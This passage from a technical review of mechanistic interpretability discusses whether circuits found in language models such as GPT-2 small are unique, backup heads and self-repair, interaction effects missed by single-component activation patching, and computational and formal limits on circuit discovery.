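- **Scope.** The study covers one model family, two simple tasks and one kind of variation in the prompts. It relies mainly on ACDC, although a check with EAP-IG also found no consistent advantage for a circuit's own band.

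### Almost separate circuits for IOI

The copying circuits differed because the search happened to keep different edges. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for different circuits deliberately. They learned a mask for each edge of GPT-2 small, much as Edge Pruning does, but set removed edges to zero. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges.

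On IOI, this gave one circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289, with only 96 edges in common (a Jaccard similarity of 4.1%). Both circuits still gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, with accuracies of 91% to 100%. Chen and colleagues conclude that each circuit is one of many valid ways to do the task, all of which are active when the model runs normally.

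The first part of this conclusion has better support than the second. Running a subgraph alone shows that it can do the task, but not that the full model uses it that way. When the researchers removed the first circuit and ran the rest of the model, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. If the second circuit were independent, we would expect it to keep working.

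The shared edges may be the reason. Chen and colleagues describe an overlap of 4.1% as close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, half as many as the two circuits did. In 20 searches with the penalty, 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Each circuit had about 930 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges, so no edge would be expected to appear in all 20 by chance. Those 11 edges alone scored over 90%, which suggests that the circuits do share a common core.

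They then reduced the core to three edges, which still scored 86.7%. The edges run from the input to MLP 0, from MLP 0 to the value input of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers. With nothing feeding its query and key, it probably attends equally to every word. Because "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, the head would lower the logit of "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit. If so, this circuit gets the right answer by counting names, without any of the steps that Wang and colleagues found.

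The role of these edges in the full model is less clear. Removing any one of them hardly changed accuracy, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This is hard to reconcile with the head's usual role of making the right name less likely.

Chen and colleagues argue that even this small core is unnecessary, but when they banned its three edges, their search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full task. The search succeeded only when they split the prompts by whether the right name comes first or second. This makes the task much easier, because within each group a circuit can succeed by always choosing the name in the same position.

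The number of possible circuits also falls, though not to one, when a circuit has to reproduce more of the model's behaviour. When the team ran Edge Pruning with different random seeds and required the circuits only to favour the right name, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had a Jaccard similarity of 0.06. When the circuits also had to match the model's probabilities for all other words, the lowest similarity was 0.34.

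The paper also gives a theoretical argument that such alternatives should exist. If each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the answer, different sets of edges can have the same total. For example, if three edges contribute 5, 3 and 2, the first contributes as much as the other two combined. A model with thousands of edges has so many subsets that some very different ones must have almost equal totals. This explains why a search can find alternatives, but it doesn't show that they are separate mechanisms in the model.

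### Different groups of neurons that change an answer

A smaller experiment looks for alternatives inside a circuit-sized group of neurons. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had shown that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a Lion King riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons such a change requires. He used groups of 12 neurons in smaller models so that he could test all 4,096 subsets of each group.

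One two-step question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons at the last token with those from "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The model then preferred "Simba", the intermediate answer. The same kind of swap worked for most of the two-step questions, while swapping random neurons never had this effect.

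| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which all 12 neurons change the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Fewest neurons needed for the Lion King question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Questions on which two separate subsets each change the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Two separate subsets of neurons can each change the answer and still belong to one mechanism. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 and each of four neurons lowers the lead by 1.5. Any two of them are enough to change the answer, so the group contains two separate pairs, even if all four neurons carry the same signal. The data fit this explanation fairly well, since the neurons' effects roughly added up. Separate subsets were also more common when the lead was small (13 of 15 cases) than when it was large (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cut-off between small and large after seeing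 some of the results.

The groups were specific to their question. Subsets with a strong effect on one wording of the question also had a strong effect on others, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. But on a different two-step question, the full group typically removed only 9% to 18% of the right answer's lead.

In a separate experiment on capital cities, random neurons were too weak a control. Setting 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero lowered the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The model depended on these neurons' output, which was nearly the same for every question, so there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

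These are pilot results. They cover at most 11 two-step questions per model, and all the interventions were at the last token.

### What an overlap score depends on

Several of these arguments rely on overlap scores, which can mislead. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of simple proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from one in which 75% of the weights were zero.

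The ten most important attention heads in each of the two models had a Jaccard similarity of 0.67, the score for two lists of ten that share eight heads. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke these ties by the order in which it listed the heads. When Sheng and Fu broke them at random, the similarity fell to 0.03, so the original similarity mostly reflected the listing order.

Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave a score of 0.163, and random selection gave 0.155. Even a high score can be uninformative. Repeated extraction from the same model gave similarities of 0.78 to 0.80, but in the sparse model random sets of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77. Researchers should therefore compare overlap scores with a random baseline and report how they resolved ties.

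Sheng and Fu also found a case where the difference between circuits did matter. The circuits for proofs that combine two rules contained components that the circuits for the separate rules lacked. In the sparse model, ablating these extra components lowered accuracy on the combined proofs from 98–100% to 30–94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed above 99%. An intervention like this one can establish whether two circuits do the same thing, which the amount of overlap between them cannot.

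### One mechanism or several?

If many circuits pass the same tests, one interpretation is that passing them doesn't justify the claim that any particular circuit is *the* mechanism. The other is that the circuits are partial descriptions of a single redundant mechanism, and each search keeps a different selection of its parts.

The second reading is better supported for the copying task. The circuits mostly work on each other's prompts, and their shared parts include the previous-token and induction heads already known to do this kind of copying. The IOI results are more ambiguous. The 11 shared edges point to a common core, but the three-edge circuit suggests that a search can also find shortcuts the model doesn't rely on.

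Neither result shows whether a model contains several independent routes to the same answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish this possibility from noise in the search and from there being several equally good subgraphs. They have direct evidence for the other two, but say that finding out whether there are independent routes would require ablating several circuits in turn.

A claim that a particular edge belongs to the mechanism is weak if it rests on a single search. A claim about the kinds of heads involved is safer, since those can stay the same while individual heads change, as Tigges and colleagues found over training. But the XOR network suggests that even a description of the steps may be one of several that fit equally well.

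Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that works, even if it isn't the only one. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. But someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs to know every circuit that can produce it.

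### Keeping the edges that recur

The practical remedy is to repeat the search on fresh prompts and keep the edges that recur. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend doing at least three runs, or at least five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. Requiring an edge to appear in every run is too strict, since their strictest core performed poorly. Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the prompts and reporting the average similarity and the variation in circuit error. They also suggest varying the settings, because a circuit that appears only under one setting is fragile.

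Voting can remove every one of a set of interchangeable edges, even when the circuit needs one of them. Suppose a model can pass on a piece of information through any of three edges, and each of three runs keeps a different one. Each run's circuit works, but none of the three edges appears in more than one circuit, so the vote removes them all and the combined circuit fails. Researchers therefore have to test the combined circuit again, at edge level and on held-out prompts. If it fails where the separate circuits succeed, the vote has probably removed interchangeable parts.

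The main obstacle is the compute required. Finding the 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or nearly ten GPU-hours each. EAP-IG takes much less compute to repeat, but in the models above 160 million parameters, its circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy when they were as small as ACDC's.

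## Testing for interactions and backup components

A researcher has to remove more than one component at once to find out whether a model has a second route to an answer. Single-component patching and EAP measure each component or edge while the rest of the model works normally. If a backup takes over when the main component is removed, both can therefore look unimportant. If a component's effect depends on the state of another component, the measured effect may no longer hold once the other one changes.

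### Backup heads and self-repair

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how well the eight backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small compensate for losing the three main ones. Removing the main name movers changed a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

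*The Hydra Effect* found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts. McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured each layer's importance both by its direct contribution to the top answer's logit and by how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer. The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because later layers also lose an input. The fall was smaller in most layers and on most prompts.

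The compensation had two causes. A later attention layer sometimes contributed more to the answer, which is called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two together made up for about 70% of the loss. The compensation was most predictable for layer 23 of 32, where the layer's direct contribution explained 92% of the variance in compensation. But almost all of the compensation there came from the MLP layers, so it was mostly weaker suppression rather than a backup taking over.

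Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model also has backup components and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads on ordinary text. They define

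self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair in the later layers of models from several families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

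Some of this repair doesn't involve a backup component. As in Drori's pruned circuits, the final normalisation scales up what an ablation leaves behind, including other components' support for the right answer. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution, on average across many layers. For one head in Pythia-160M, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was largest. Normalisation scaled up what remained on 91% of these tokens under resampling ablation and on all of them under zero ablation. A small ablation effect therefore doesn't by itself show that a backup component exists.

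Rushing and Nanda argue that circuit discovery can still work despite partial self-repair, because a few components matter far more than the rest and should stand out even if ablation understates their effects. This argument is reasonable for the most important components but weaker for borderline ones. It also fails for the IOI name movers, whose removal lowers the model's logit difference by only about a tenth.

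### Finding backups by removing the main heads

In the intact model, a fully inactive backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head. Removing either one changes nothing, and the gradient can be zero for both. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head twice, with and without the main heads:

growth = size of the head's effect with the main heads removed − size of its effect with them present

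Suppose a backup head has an effect of 0.02 while the name movers are present and 0.60 after they are removed. Its growth is the difference, 0.58. A head with an effect of 0.50 in both cases has a growth of 0, even though it matters. Effect size here measures how much the model's whole output distribution shifts, so the method can be used without specifying the right answer.

On IOI, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The figure was 67% for the best method that used only the intact model, and 58% for EAP-IG. Measuring heads only after the removal gave a lower figure, 77%, because it also picks out heads that already mattered before the removal.

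Gong and colleagues checked that these results depended on which heads they removed. They removed other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage to the task and changed the output by a similar amount. The figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. This is good evidence that the method detects backups for the name movers, rather than just heads that become important whenever the model is damaged.

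Researchers still have to check the ranking by hand. Its average precision, which depends on how many of the top-ranked heads are real backups, was 0.56, compared with 0.10 for the best intact-model method. Adding the selected heads to the circuit roughly halved a measure of incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24. Researchers also have to know the main heads in advance. The test in eight other models used a weak baseline: the method's additions improved circuits more than random additions of the same size.

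### What single patches can't reach

Backups are an extreme case of interaction between components. According to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), the score from patching one component always mixes its own effect with interaction effects, which depend on the state of other components. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) used ACDC to sort the connections in the IOI circuit by how their inputs combine. Where a component needed several inputs at once, those inputs nearly always came from heads with different functions.

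In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, a November 2026 workshop paper, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan work out which interactions single patches can miss. They start with two heads, A and B, where A's output feeds into B. They describe each head's output with one number, a for A and b for B, so every possible state of the pair is a point on a plane.

Suppose the output of B depends on the output of A through an affine (straight-line) function, b = 2a + 1. On the clean prompt, a is 1 and b is 3. Patching A makes B recompute its output, so the state (a, b) moves along the line b = 2a + 1. Patching B leaves A at its clean value, so the state moves along the line a = 1. Patching one component at a time therefore reaches only states on these two lines.

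Now compare two hypotheses about the logit difference. The first is a + b. The second adds the term (a − 1)(b − 2a − 1), whose first factor is zero on one line and whose second factor is zero on the other:

| Experiment | a | b | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Patch A, let B recompute | 3 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Patch B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Patch A, hold B at its clean value | 3 | 3 | 6 | −2 |
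| Patch both | 3 | 5 | 8 | 4 |

No amount of single patching can separate the two hypotheses, yet they disagree by 4 when both heads change.

Counting coefficients shows how much single patches can miss. Suppose the true formula is a polynomial in a and b of degree 3 or less, which has 10 coefficients. Along each line, where only a or only b varies, the formula is a cubic with 4 coefficients. The two lines share one value, at the clean state, so together they fix 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 quantities and leave 30% of the formula undetermined. With five components, the polynomial has 56 coefficients and single patches fix 16, leaving 71% undetermined.

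Which interaction terms the test can miss depends on the type of connection. For normalisation, it can miss only terms of degree 5 or higher, and for an idealised softmax it doesn't miss any polynomial terms.

Trained models don't follow exact lines, so Kadu and colleagues also examined 185 runs in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each involving a pair of attention layers. No cubic term was completely invisible to single patching. But in 171 runs, the hidden term for the connection between the two layers was over ten times as large, in mean square, when both were patched together. In 180 runs, the advantage of joint patching was greater for this term than for 95% of randomly chosen terms. These figures measure how visible an interaction would be if it existed, not whether the models contain one. The researchers designed the analysis after collecting the data.

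### A direct test on the IOI circuit

To test for an interaction directly, one needs the two experiments at the bottom of the table. Kadu and colleagues combine them with the clean run and the patch of B:

interaction = (both patched) − (A patched, B held clean) − (B patched) + (clean run)

For the first hypothesis, this is 8 − 6 − 6 + 4 = 0, so B has the same effect whether or not A has changed. For the second, it is 4 + 2 − 6 + 4 = 4.

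They applied the test to pairs of an S-inhibition head and a name mover in GPT-2 small. In the median run, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size, measured as a root mean square over 256 combinations of patched values. The largest single deviation in a run was typically 17.4%.

The result is reassuring for anyone who reuses single-head measurements on this circuit, but Kadu and colleagues call it exploratory. A preregistered repetition on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small interaction. But the planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their interactions were too close to numerical noise.

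The test also leaves out the main effect of S-inhibition heads, which is to change where the name movers attend. The researchers fixed the name mover's output in every run, so they measured only how later parts of the model combine the two heads' outputs. And they didn't test pairs of main and backup name movers, where Gong and colleagues' results suggest a large interaction.

A formula fitted to single-patch data can't replace the extra experiments. When Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic, its predictions of the interaction were off by 7.45 logits, whereas predicting zero was off by only 0.01.

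### Searching over sets of components

Gong and colleagues' method begins with known main heads. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) try to find interacting heads without knowing the main heads in advance. They explain the problem with a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock breaks it first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so removing her throw seems to make no difference. Her throw does make a difference if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

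The equivalent in a model is to patch one group of heads while holding some later heads, called **witnesses**, at their clean values so that they can't compensate. When the team patched each group in the IOI circuit, adding witnesses raised the main name movers' score from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowered the backup name movers' score from 0.74 to 0.60. The scores without witnesses suggest that the backups are more active than their name implies, since patching them in an otherwise intact model had a clear effect.

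The method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets of heads to try:

1. Give every attention head an adjustable score, initially 0.
2. Draw random sets of heads, favouring those with high scores.
3. Patch all the heads in a set together, with or without witnesses, and measure how far the logit difference falls.
4. Use gradients to raise the scores of heads whose inclusion makes the fall larger.
5. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets, then rank the heads by the gradients recorded along the way.

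The large sets of heads tested at the start can reveal effects that appear only when several heads change together. The smaller sets tested later help separate the heads that matter from those that were only sampled with them.

The team tested the rankings on five tasks in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. "Kill" is the share of the behaviour lost when the circuit is patched, which is 1 minus the completeness ratio used earlier. "Net" subtracts the average damage to other tasks. All the scores in the table give extra weight to small circuits, and higher is better:

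| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching each head separately | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Matryoshka Attribution also learns its ranking. In the rows for EAP, EAP-IG and separate patching, heads are ranked by signed scores, which worked better on average than ignoring the sign.

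JuntaLearner clearly beats the gradient methods, but with one setting per model it is only 0.01 ahead of patching each head separately. The scores in the top row are inflated because they use the best-scoring settings for each task and measure. Either interactions matter less on these tasks than the name mover example suggests, or the search doesn't yet make good use of them.

Starting with large sets helped on all three models, but witnesses were less useful. Using all eligible later heads as witnesses, which means holding them fixed, lowered every score in GPT-2 small and Llama and improved only the net score in Qwen.

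JuntaLearner's clearest practical advantage is its speed in the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B. On the slowest task, it took 14 to 16 minutes, while patching each head took 97 minutes. In the two smaller models, it was 2 to 8 times slower than patching.

### What can be proved about a circuit

A learned search is not guaranteed to find the smallest circuit or every backup component. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied which questions about circuits efficient algorithms can answer. Their proofs cover multi-layer perceptrons of any size, with single neurons as the components.

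Many natural questions about circuits are NP-hard. No known algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and most computer scientists think none exists. Examples include finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's output on a single input, and finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output. These problems remain hard for shallow networks, and the paper also rules out several kinds of approximate solution.

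These are worst-case results, so a particular trained network could be easier to search. They don't apply directly to circuits of attention heads, but they are relevant to searches among the neurons in a transformer's multi-layer perceptrons.

Adolfi and colleagues also identify problems that can be solved efficiently, such as finding a **quasi-minimal** circuit, which works and contains at least one component known to be essential. If the full network works and the empty one fails, removing components in a fixed order must break the behaviour at some point. A binary search would find such a point in about 15 tests for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small. The rest of the circuit may still contain many unnecessary components. Adolfi and colleagues think ACDC often gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding such circuits.

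Researchers can also test whether a behaviour survives the removal of any combination of components from a short list. This is easy for ten components, which have 1,024 subsets, but thirty components have more than a billion.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, obtain guarantees for small vision networks. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verification program then tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a set distance of each other for *every* image in a small neighbourhood around the test images. The search removes a component only if the proof succeeds for the remaining circuit.

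| Network's task | Components | Ordinary circuits that pass | Time for a guaranteed circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a taxiing aircraft | 8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

The same search produced the ordinary circuits in less than a second by checking the distance only on sample images. The guaranteed circuits were at most about three components larger. A second guarantee, covering a continuous range of replacement activations, took up to 90 minutes per circuit. The largest of these networks has half as many components as GPT-2 small has attention heads, so the method is still far from scaling to language models.

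Hadad and colleagues also show how removing components one at a time can make a circuit look minimal when it isn't. Suppose three components output x₂, x₁ and x₁, each either 0 or 1, and the circuit returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel out, so the answer is always x₂. The circuit still works with both copies removed, but removing only one breaks it, so each copy looks essential when tested alone.

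If adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, a single pass of one-at-a-time removal leaves a circuit with no removable subset. Hadad and colleagues prove that their combined guarantee meets this condition under certain assumptions about the replacement activations. Ordinary faithfulness scores don't meet it, because adding a component like a negative name mover can lower the score.

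### Which joint tests are worth running

The most useful additional test is to remove the main components of a finished circuit and measure all the others again. For the three name movers in GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues' method needs 284 evaluations, two for each of the 141 other heads and two shared ones. This takes little compute compared with an ACDC search, and it is worth doing whenever someone claims that a circuit is complete or wants to disable a behaviour. Repeating the measurement with the normalisation factors frozen helps to distinguish backup components from the effects of rescaling.

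The four-run interaction test is worthwhile when an explanation predicts what will happen if two components change together. It needs only two more runs than single patching for each combination of values. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit form a manageable 325 pairs, but the edges of GPT-2 small form about 528 million pairs, so a researcher has to choose those that are connected in the explanation or that seem to do the same job.

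Testing every subset makes sense for a group of about ten components that might replace one another. A learned search over sets is better in a large model, where patching each head is slow, or when removing one behaviour with little damage to others. Single patches are often enough to find just the few largest contributors to a behaviour, but a low score does not prove that a component is irrelevant.
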